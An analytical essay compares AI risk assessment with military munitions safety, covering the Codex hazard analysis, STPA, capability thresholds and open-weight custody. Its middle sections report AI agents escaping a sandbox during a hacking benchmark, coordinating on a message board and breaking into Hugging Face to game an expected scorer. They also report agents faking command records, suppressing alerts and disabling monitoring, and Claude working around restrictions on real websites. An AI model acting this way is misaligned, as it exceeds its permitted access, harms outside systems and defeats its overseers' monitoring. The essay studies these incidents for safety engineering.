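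In another sample, Codex adds bugs to code that already has some, and the rating also goes from 2B to 2C. In the third, hostile groups use Codex to help build aerospace or weapons systems. The rating starts at 1E, catastrophic but improbable, and becomes 3E after limits are placed on the number of requests and on the generation of helper functions. These limits might make such a project slower or less likely, but it is hard to see why they would make its consequences less severe.

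Beyond these samples, the priority risks included insecure code, programmers who trust the model too much, unclear legal liability and lost jobs. The team divided their remedies into those that developers could apply immediately and those that needed more research or resources. The first group included documentation, request limits, filters, monitoring of customers, and tools that scan code for known flaws. Most changes to the model itself, such as a new architecture or training data without code libraries useful for surveillance and hacking, were in the second. This roughly reverses the standard's order of remedies. The team acknowledged that the remedies available immediately did not reflect how severe the risks were.

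### One probability, two kinds of exposure

A year later, the lead author rated the biased-code hazard critical and occasional in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), and gave "occasional" a range of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Khlaaf doesn't state whether this is the chance per completion, per user or over the life of the whole service, and these differ enormously.

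*Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a set of 2005 conference slides by McAllister and Turner, gives the probability ranges from version D, the one before the current standard. Over the life of an individual item, "occasional" ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and "probable" from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Khlaaf's range therefore covers both levels, including the one at which the Codex team's table calls for stopping operations. The slides also trace the figure of one in a million to the munitions field, where it "seemed 'unapproachable'".

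For a shell, the choice between a failure rate per item and a failure rate per use hardly matters, because a crew fires each shell once. A model is one item with an enormous number of uses. Suppose an army eventually fires all 100,000 of its shells, and a coding model receives 10 million requests a day that could trigger a certain fault. Both numbers are invented, and the table shows the expected number of failures.

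| Chance of failure per use | All 100,000 shells | The model, in one day | The model, in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 3,650 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.65 million |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 1 million | 365 million |

The first row matches a real requirement in *MIL-STD-1316E*, a US military standard for fuzes, which permits at most one safety failure per million fuzes before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence. This is an older version; Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, dates revision F to 2017. At this rate, the army has about a 10 percent chance of seeing any failure before it runs out of shells. The model fails ten times on its first day and can keep failing for as long as people use it.

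To reduce the model's expected failures to 0.1 a year, the developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 36.5 billion requests. Testing could hardly confirm such a rate, because 95 percent confidence would require about 110 billion representative requests in a row without a failure, which is 30 years of the model's traffic.

This comparison makes the model look worse than it is in one respect, because a biased line of code is only a hazard. The programmer may reject it, or the program may never run. Khlaaf's method multiplies severity by the probability of the hazardous condition, while under MIL-STD-882E engineers estimate the probability of the mishap itself. If one biased completion in 10,000 led to serious harm, Khlaaf's range would imply between 1 and 100 serious harms a day. This estimate depends heavily on the fraction of biased completions that lead to serious harm, which neither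 analysis provides.

Heavy use also makes failure rates easier to measure. An army could own 100,000 shells for decades without learning whether their true failure rate was one in a million or one in ten million. The developer of a busy hosted model could find out within days if somebody recognizes the failures. That is harder than noticing an exploding shell, because biased or insecure code can look normal.

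### How the analysis aged

A shell that passed its tests in 2022 should behave the same way in 2026, apart from the slow chemical changes that inspectors check for. Coding models have changed much more. By 2026 they work as agents that read a whole codebase, plan changes across many files, run the program and correct their own mistakes. They often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, which Codex could not do.

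This matters most for the weapons hazard. The team rated it improbable because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks, so the risk was acceptable after a management review. Without that limitation, an assessor might raise the probability one level, to remote, and upper management would have to decide whether to accept the risk. At two levels higher, occasional, the rule would be to stop operations. The original rating may have been right for Codex and still not apply to its successors.

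The controls are also out of date. Restricting helper functions would severely limit a coding agent. The team also suggested adding delays between requests so that programmers would review each suggestion, which makes little sense for an agent that people use because it can work unattended. A check for answers without code is no use for a model that is also supposed to explain code and hold ordinary conversations.

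Some hazards have probably shrunk, since newer models are much less likely to call functions that do not exist. But people have less reason to check better code, and the Codex team already worried about programmers "falling asleep at the wheel".

Khlaaf and colleagues recommended continuous evaluation and expected the weapons risk to grow as models advanced. The pace of change makes such evaluation difficult. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers have traditionally put most of their effort into the decision to deploy a system and looked less closely at later updates. Developers of general-purpose models release new versions much faster than developers of traditional systems, and users can adapt a model after its release.

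### No stated conditions of use

In the 2023 report, Khlaaf criticized the Codex analysis for not explaining how to carry out such an assessment across many applications. Khlaaf also wrote that its six groups of causes were too general to help anyone identify particular hazards systematically. Trail of Bits, a security company, first published the report in March 2023, and Khlaaf posted it to a public archive of research papers in June 2026.

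Khlaaf's remedy was the operational design domain, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions in which designers expect a system to work properly. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow, so its designers state where and when it may drive itself, and safety engineers assess it within those limits. General-purpose models have no such description. According to Khlaaf, this makes assessing their risks "intractable", because they have too many applications and each has its own risks. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs against particular requirements, and nobody has a procedure for certifying a generic vehicle.

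Assessors would describe an AI system's conditions of use by specifying the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. They would then look for hazards in combinations of these. One of Khlaaf's examples is a program for detecting skin cancer that was trained on too few pictures of darker skin and so misclassifies some patients' cancers as harmless marks.

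Khlaaf's report lists 17 fields of application, 8 roles for people and 19 protected characteristics, which already make 2,584 combinations to assess. If a hospital chooses a single field, 152 remain, which a team of assessors could work through. The lists are only a starting point, but they show how much a fixed purpose reduces the work.

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) applies a similar idea inside engineering firms. It sorts each use of a language model by how independently the model acts and how much damage an error could do. A tool that summarizes documents needs monitoring, while one that drafts design requirements needs explicit checks before the firm relies on it. The same model can appear at both levels because the paper treats risk as "not a fixed property of the model itself".

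An operational design domain can therefore restore a fixed purpose when an organization deploys a model for one job and controls how its staff use it. It helps much less when the model is open to the public, because users can ignore the developer's stated uses, and the developer then needs a way to detect and stop all other uses. The Codex team tried to do this by checking for answers without code, which could work only because Codex was supposed to produce nothing but code.

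### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, was responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts. He draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in systems that depend on software.

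The argument begins with a distinction between reliability and safety. A part is reliable if it does its job consistently, but its safety depends on the whole system around it, including the people. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet airliners can fly safely because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Conversely, a face recognition system could work perfectly and help a government persecute a minority. So testing a model on its own cannot establish that it is safe.

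Dobbe then discusses what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no such physical limit, so designers keep adding functions until nobody understands the result. Leveson thought the most serious problems arise when nobody knows what the software should or should not do. Large general-purpose models are an extreme case because even their makers cannot explain how they work internally. Dobbe concludes that many safety-critical settings should use simpler systems built for the job.

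Dobbe's argument is convincing about tests of isolated models, but it does not quite justify calling the whole idea a contradiction. If an unreliable forecast can be part of a safe flight, an unreliable general-purpose model might be part of a safe hospital or factory. The argument is strongest when the system around the model has no clear limits, as with a chatbot that anyone can use for anything.

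Joshua Achiam, a member of the Codex team, has long argued for borrowing from established engineering. He wanted AI researchers to write hundreds of pages specifying how a model should behave in different applications and what error rates were acceptable. An online essay, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replies that this cannot work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that could found and run an innovative company by itself. The builders of a sensor know exactly what it should measure and how accurately, but nobody could write such a specification for a company founder, whose value lies in doing things that nobody had thought of. A long list of prohibitions would not help much either, since a capable system could look for loopholes.

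The essay nevertheless treats the engineers' habits as the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and says nobody knows how to apply them to AI models. A commenter objected that developers already write long specifications for current chatbots, covering requests for weapons, medical advice and much else. These specifications give testers something to check, but they describe how a model should respond and cannot list everything people will do with its answers.

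### Assessing the model and its uses separately

McDermid and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, suggest dividing the work into "upstream" safety, which covers dangers a model poses in any setting, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, and "downstream" safety, which covers the dangers of a particular application. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it can use near frail people, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

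Traditional engineering has tried something like upstream analysis. A safety standard for cars lets engineers assess a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the York researchers advised on such an assessment of an electric motor. The assessors had to consider every possible arrangement, such as a motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle plus one at each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Even though a motor only turns wheels, this was harder than analyzing an actual design.

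The researchers hope that downstream engineers can at least learn from upstream tests what kinds of failure to look for. One known kind is distribution shift, in which a model operates in conditions unlike those it was trained on. For a self-driving car trained on French roads, engineers might then ask whether German road signs differ in meaning or size from those in the training data. The researchers say that turning general warnings into specific questions systematically still needs research.

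With this division of labor, the engineers who build the car again have a fixed purpose to analyze. But when people use a general-purpose model directly, no downstream engineer has analyzed the application. The York researchers would make national AI regulators responsible for such uses. A regulator could watch for large effects, such as interference in elections, but its list of uses would be no more complete than the developer's.

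### Fixing the hazard instead of the use

Developers can also shorten the list by choosing a few severe dangers and testing whether a model has the abilities that would make them possible. Google DeepMind's framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe its 2024 version, covered four dangers: a model acquiring resources and running copies of itself, help with biological threats, automated cyberattacks, and a large acceleration of AI research. For each, the company set critical capability levels, thresholds beyond which a model may pose heightened risk without further safeguards. Under its framework at the time, OpenAI tested for cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, persuasion, and autonomy.

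*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the resulting policies as if-then commitments, in which the developer must apply certain protections if a model reaches a certain ability. Thresholds build on what worked best in the Codex analysis, where the weapons rating depended directly on what the model could do. They also avoid having to estimate a probability for every use, because a tester can find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without knowing how many of its users will want one.

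Thresholds give testers a finite list of dangers and a reason to act, which is part of what a weapon's fixed purpose supplied. But the list contains only dangers that somebody has already thought of and considered severe enough. The Codex team rated biased code and ordinary bugs at the level for stopping operations, yet neither would trigger any of the 2024 thresholds. A threshold is also little help in judging how much danger a model adds when similar tools are already available, which became an issue in the June 2026 export order.

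Crossing a threshold also doesn't settle how good the safeguards must be. For one of its levels, Google DeepMind's framework called for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that incidents would stay below a set number. The York researchers note that for dangers this severe, any number above zero seems too high. They suggest counting the times a safeguard has to intervene, so that several layers would have to fail before anyone came to harm. They also note that jailbreak tests succeeded tens of percent of the time, while traditional safety targets may be at most one failure in a million operations. How bad that success rate is depends on the application, which these frameworks mostly leave out.

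### Analyzing who controls what

Mylius recommends a method that Leveson developed for complex systems, called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). As of September 2025, developers' published frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but did not describe a systematic way to find hazards. STPA has four steps:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, and which states of the system could lead to them.
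2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what information comes back.
3. For every control action, ask how it could become unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

At the third step, analysts consider four possibilities: the action does not happen, it happens when it should not, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. For example, a filter that blocks insecure code might miss a flaw, block a harmless program, respond after the programmer has already copied the code, or stay switched off too long after an update. The fourth step would then cover the technical fault as well as human factors, such as a manager who delayed a repair because customers were complaining.

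Unlike methods that start from broken parts, STPA can identify possible accidents in which every part works as intended. It need not take much staff time either. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Fixing these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Critics could object that the method is slow, needs scarce expertise and depends on judgment. Mylius answers that a developer can begin with the worst losses, and that judgment is hard to avoid when there is little data on severe AI accidents.

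Of the three replies, STPA depends least on the system having a fixed purpose. It starts from a list of losses, which can be short even when the possible uses are open-ended, and the Codex team needed only four. However, the analysts have to know who controls the system. For a hosted model, the diagram can include the developer's filters, account checks and power to withdraw the service, although it becomes vague where customers build their own products on the model. For an open-weight model, most of those controls disappear once somebody downloads the file, and the analysts do not know who controls it from then on. STPA also does not produce a probability, so an official cannot use it to decide whether the biased-code hazard belongs at 2B or 2C.

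## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI held the weights, its own staff ran the test, and no other organization shared responsibility for it. Custody, vetted users and a single accountable owner, three of the four assumptions behind munitions safety practice, therefore roughly held. Because the break-in did not result from theft, malicious customers or unclear ownership, the case is useful for studying problems that come from the model itself.

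### A test with the safeguards off

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 incident report that it runs such tests without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers, because it wants to measure the most a model can do. Without the classifiers, safety depended heavily on isolating the agents.

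OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct route to the internet. But the agents could fetch software packages from a shared server inside the company's research network. They found they could leave messages for each other on this server, and then used previously unknown flaws in its software to reach the internet.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

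### What the agents were after

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

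Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without using the intended flaws. OpenAI had not set up a check for this, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected.

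The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. METR used AI tools to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. For about 60 percent, the scorer was the main reason. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face came to a similar conclusion. METR did not inspect its classifications closely, and the two motives overlap, so the disagreement may be small. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no particular interest in harming Hugging Face.

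The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. One noted that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A third, which had found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and politely ask for access, because it thought this would probably be unwanted contact or social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). METR found no agent that alerted a human, and at most six that considered it.

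No person intended the break-in, so it would count as a mishap under MIL-STD-882E, though to Hugging Face it looked like a deliberate attack. Armed forces can usually assign accidents to safety engineers and theft to security staff, but an agent can cause an accident by breaking into someone else's systems.

### What they reached, and who noticed

The agents started with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. According to OpenAI, they then ran commands on 41 of the production "workers" that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code on a worker, they had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. They also broke into a test application that another company's customer was running on rented computing power.

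Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not detect a problem itself until July 19, when agents were taking control of parts of its research network. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, which helped the companies realize they were investigating the same incident.

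After that, OpenAI's custody of the weights helped. By July 23, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work using that family of research models and locked away the weights, much as the Army suspends an ammunition lot. On July 29, it shut down another version it had missed. Even with every copy on its own computers, OpenAI needed an accurate inventory to stop them all.

METR's investigation was limited to seven agreed questions and a period that OpenAI chose, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter argued that no other industry would call this independent and wanted investigators to have the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.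 METR stands by its conclusions. Its figures for agents and messages are probably more reliable than its account of the agents' motives, because it could trace the messages to the agents that wrote them.

### How a test range limits harm

Armed forces design weapons test ranges around the most harm each item could do. Range staff work out how far a shell could fly and how far its fragments could scatter, add a margin, and keep people out of that area. Storage distances around a magazine follow the same principle.

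On level ground with no air resistance, a shell fired at speed v can travel at most v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 800 meters per second, this is about 65 kilometers, and air resistance makes the real distance much shorter. Firing a thousand shells makes an accident more likely, but it doesn't increase how far any one of them can travel.

METR judged that the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. As soon as one agent posted the details of a discovery, hundreds of others had access to them.

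A munition also does not act on its own initiative. Some missiles steer themselves toward a target, and they may go astray during a test. But they have limited fuel and respond only to what their sensors can detect, and range staff can fit them with a device that destroys them if they leave their planned path. OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves because it seemed useful, and when one way in failed they looked for another. An agent may search for gaps in the barriers around it, whereas a shell or fragment hits a gap in a range's barrier only by chance.

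Distance protects against an explosion because the pressure falls as it spreads, but it gives no protection on a network, where an attack on a server can work just as well from another continent. Isolation therefore depends entirely on the barriers, and the developer has to decide how strong to make them.

### What is an agent's maximum effect?

A developer could try to estimate the maximum effect from the model's measured abilities, but OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure those abilities, so it had to build the barrier before it knew what the barrier needed to withstand. The developer can start from earlier models and add a margin, but the right margin also depends on how many agents run, how long they work and whether they can communicate. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more time to reason. A short test with one agent would therefore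 be a poor guide to a long test with thousands.

Another approach is to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until the developer has shown otherwise, as the security company Sophos recommends in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. Authorizing an agent to attack one target does not confine it to that target. In an Anthropic test that Sophos cites, a model published a software package on a public registry, affecting 15 systems.

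Under that assumption, the possible damage includes harm to hospitals, banks and power companies. That is far too much for a larger safety zone to contain, so the developer has to cut the connection instead. A computer with no link to any other has a much clearer maximum effect, which is damage to that computer plus whatever people do with the information they take from it. OpenAI could probably have come closer to this by putting the necessary packages in each sandbox in advance. That would have been less convenient and might have made some tasks harder to test, but it would have removed the shared server that the agents used to get out.

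An agent's maximum effect therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. A shell carries the same explosive everywhere, but the same agent may be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous on one with a single overlooked network connection.

### Was it ordinary negligence?

A skeptic could reply that OpenAI had put a dangerous item on a badly run range, and that stricter discipline would have prevented the accident without any new theory of safety. OpenAI's own timeline gives this argument considerable support.

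| Date in 2026 | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents getting disallowed internet access | Agents continued to exchange messages in June |
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4–5 | The package server failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control | OpenAI replaced the server and fixed known flaws |
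| July 7 | No new warning | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, and agents reached the internet early the next day |

The June 27 decision is the clearest contrast with munitions practice. When a shell malfunctions, the local ammunition officer suspends the lot before the investigation is finished. If OpenAI had likewise suspended ExploitGym until the right people understood the message board, the July break-in would probably not have happened. The company had a single owner, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the agents' actions were.

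California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. Xinhua reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Bonta wants the court to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. These claims remain allegations, but the timeline in OpenAI's own report supports the one about missed warnings.

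The company's changes since July also suggest that better discipline would have helped. OpenAI removed the package server from that research environment, required stronger sandboxes and added separate layers of network controls. It is also expanding automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show within 30 minutes of receiving an alert that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company is judging its own system in hindsight, but the estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly.

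Other evidence suggests that the problem went beyond poor discipline. OpenAI had just repaired the server when the agents found another way through it. The company also traced some of the behavior to training, where models had earned rewards for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. In one training run, models probed outside their assigned environment more often over time. A munitions engineer would call this tendency a defect in the product, which tighter isolation would contain but not remove. OpenAI now plans to detect and discourage such behavior during training as well.

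Unlike a shell, which cannot alter the radar record of its flight, an agent can also interfere with the instruments that staff use to monitor it. METR found faked records of commands or their results in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, although these appeared to be small tests. OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

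A spokesperson for OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit singled out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This is a weak defense against a negligence claim, since a widely known problem is easier to foresee. The scale of the attack was harder to predict. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator recalls hearing that agents had left each other notes and assuming that the reports were garbled or described something minor. But even without predicting a coordinated attack by 700 agents, OpenAI should have known to keep the test off after its agents had escaped.

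Poor discipline is therefore a persuasive explanation for why this break-in was not prevented. But developers can't simply copy the rules of a weapons range, because those rules rely on knowing a weapon's maximum effect. A developer testing agents has to keep checking whether its barriers still work and stop the test when something unexpected happens.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined three earlier incidents in which Claude had similarly attacked real systems during security tests. It attributed them partly to "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A review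 of recent tests in Anthropic's sandboxes found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems it was not supposed to reach, but found that models had exploited badly configured sandboxes.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that the company also planned better monitoring and more frequent reports on its models' behavior.

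Suspending internet access during testing is the nearest equivalent to clearing a range, and it should prevent many accidents of this kind. It also makes the tests less realistic, because customers use Claude on the live internet. A model that behaves well in a closed environment may behave differently when it can submit a real form or log in to a real server.

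## gpt-oss and the custody of models that can be copied

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could lock away the weights of its research models because it held every copy. It had given up that option with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI could not take the files back once people had downloaded them, so it had to judge before release how much harm strangers might do with the models.

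### Retraining the model as an attacker would

Developers had usually estimated the risk of an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the version the developer publishes, which users can retrain. The Army can qualify a shell by testing the exact design that soldiers will fire, but the developer of an open-weight model does not know which version people will end up using.

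The team, all at OpenAI, therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model and tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could improve a finished model but not build a comparable one from scratch.

OpenAI's researchers first gave gpt-oss further training that brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without making it worse at tests of general ability. They then trained it on biology questions and hacking exercises, with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI did not publish the retrained weights.

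Because OpenAI could do little about gpt-oss after release, it gave more weight than before to what the model would add to the tools people already had. It compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from China (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A retrained gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably fall below "High" too.

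| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking tests | No better on any test | No comparison |

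The retrained model beat human experts on one set of written biology questions but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The retraining barely improved its hacking. No model, including o3, could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, problems that are not specific to hacking.

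The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to reach a 75 percent success rate. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of an open-source program for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available to the public. OpenAI released the model partly because of these results.

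### What the study could not settle

A study like this can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. The team used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and someone else might find a better method. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. However, the team did not retrain the three Chinese models, whose worst-case abilities were presumably higher than their scores, so gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous by comparison than it was.

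The findings also go out of date, even though the published weights stay the same. People now have better software for running a model as an agent and better ways to retrain it, and they can apply both to weights released in 2025. OpenAI could repeat its study every year, much as inspectors recheck old ammunition, but it could not withdraw gpt-oss if the results got worse.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing a new model with existing ones. Suppose each new open-weight model scores two points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best one already available. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet after ten releases the best public model scores 20 points higher, an increase that nobody decided to release. The team therefore advises developers to consider absolute risk as well. Engineers using MIL-STD-882E already do this, since they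 rate the hazard itself, regardless of what weapons other armies have.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

By late 2026, gpt-oss's scores are mainly of historical interest. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic so much money. They add that hardly anyone had used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work.

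Several analysts have measured how long ago the best hosted models reached the scores that open-weight models have now. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of December 3, 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months, both on a general index of ability and in the length of the tasks a model can finish. The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model at hacking and is six to seven months behind the leading hosted models.

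If that gap holds, a hacking ability that exists only on a developer's computers in June will probably be available for download around the new year. Armed forces can keep a shell from outsiders for as long as they guard it, but a developer that guards its weights perfectly can only delay outsiders' access to similar abilities, because somebody else will publish a model that has them. The delay is worth having if defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

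### Why nobody can recall published weights

The *International AI Safety Report* states that after a model's weights are published, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Lot suspension therefore has no equivalent for published weights, because the developer can neither find all the copies nor order people to stop using them.

A website can count downloads of a model, but it cannot track copies that people share on disks. Software can identify an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and people routinely retrain models and publish the results under new names. The developer's license may forbid harmful uses, but the developer can't enforce it without first finding the offender.

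OpenAI could still publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, and many companies would switch. That would help with an ordinary defect, such as a tendency to write insecure code, but not much with misuse. When the Army suspends a lot of shells that burst in the barrel, the gunners want to comply because the defect could kill them. Someone who wants help with an attack, however, wants a copy that no longer refuses.

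### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Physical custody also fails sometimes. A 2021 Associated Press investigation, reported in the Christian Science Monitor's *Why are US military weapons going missing?*, found that at least 1,900 US military firearms were lost or stolen in the 2010s, which is certainly an undercount, and that some turned up in violent crimes. The Army accounted for most of them. The tally in Task & Purpose's *The US Army beat every other service in losing track of weapons* includes 1,179 rifles, 694 handguns and 74 machine guns. Many of the weapons had been gone for weeks before anybody noticed, according to Coffee or Die, a magazine for military readers.

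Military officials respond, in WPTV's *AP's investigation into missing US military guns*, that the missing guns are a tiny fraction of a stockpile of several million and that they have recovered some of them. If the stockpile is three million, the services lose about one gun in 16,000 each year. That is a respectable record for guns, because each loss puts one more gun into the wrong hands. The same failure rate would be worse for model weights, because a single stolen copy can be duplicated for everyone who wants one.

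The Army can also discover that a weapon is missing, because somebody eventually counts the racks, finds an empty place and looks up the serial number. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a developer has to detect the copying itself, from records of who opened the file and how much data left its network.

There may be little time to stop a model's weights from being copied. The larger gpt-oss file is about 65 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about nine minutes. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with researchers it had vetted, but somebody posted them online within about a week.

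A developer can protect weights better if it keeps them on a few closely guarded computers and gives staff programs that can use the weights but don't let anyone copy them. It can also limit how fast data leaves those computers. At one megabit per second, a file the size of gpt-oss would take six days to copy out, which gives security staff a reasonable chance to notice. These measures matter for open-weight models too, until release. OpenAI's study was useful only because the company could still have decided not to publish the weights, and a thief who copied them during the tests would have taken away that choice.

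### Distillation

Such limits protect the file, but a competitor can also learn from the answers that a hosted model sends to its customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude, through more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic accused seven, including Alibaba, whose campaign was far larger than the earlier ones, according to figures in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

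| Campaign | Reported | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, ways around politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Operators affiliated with Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million, from May to July | Claude's written reasoning |

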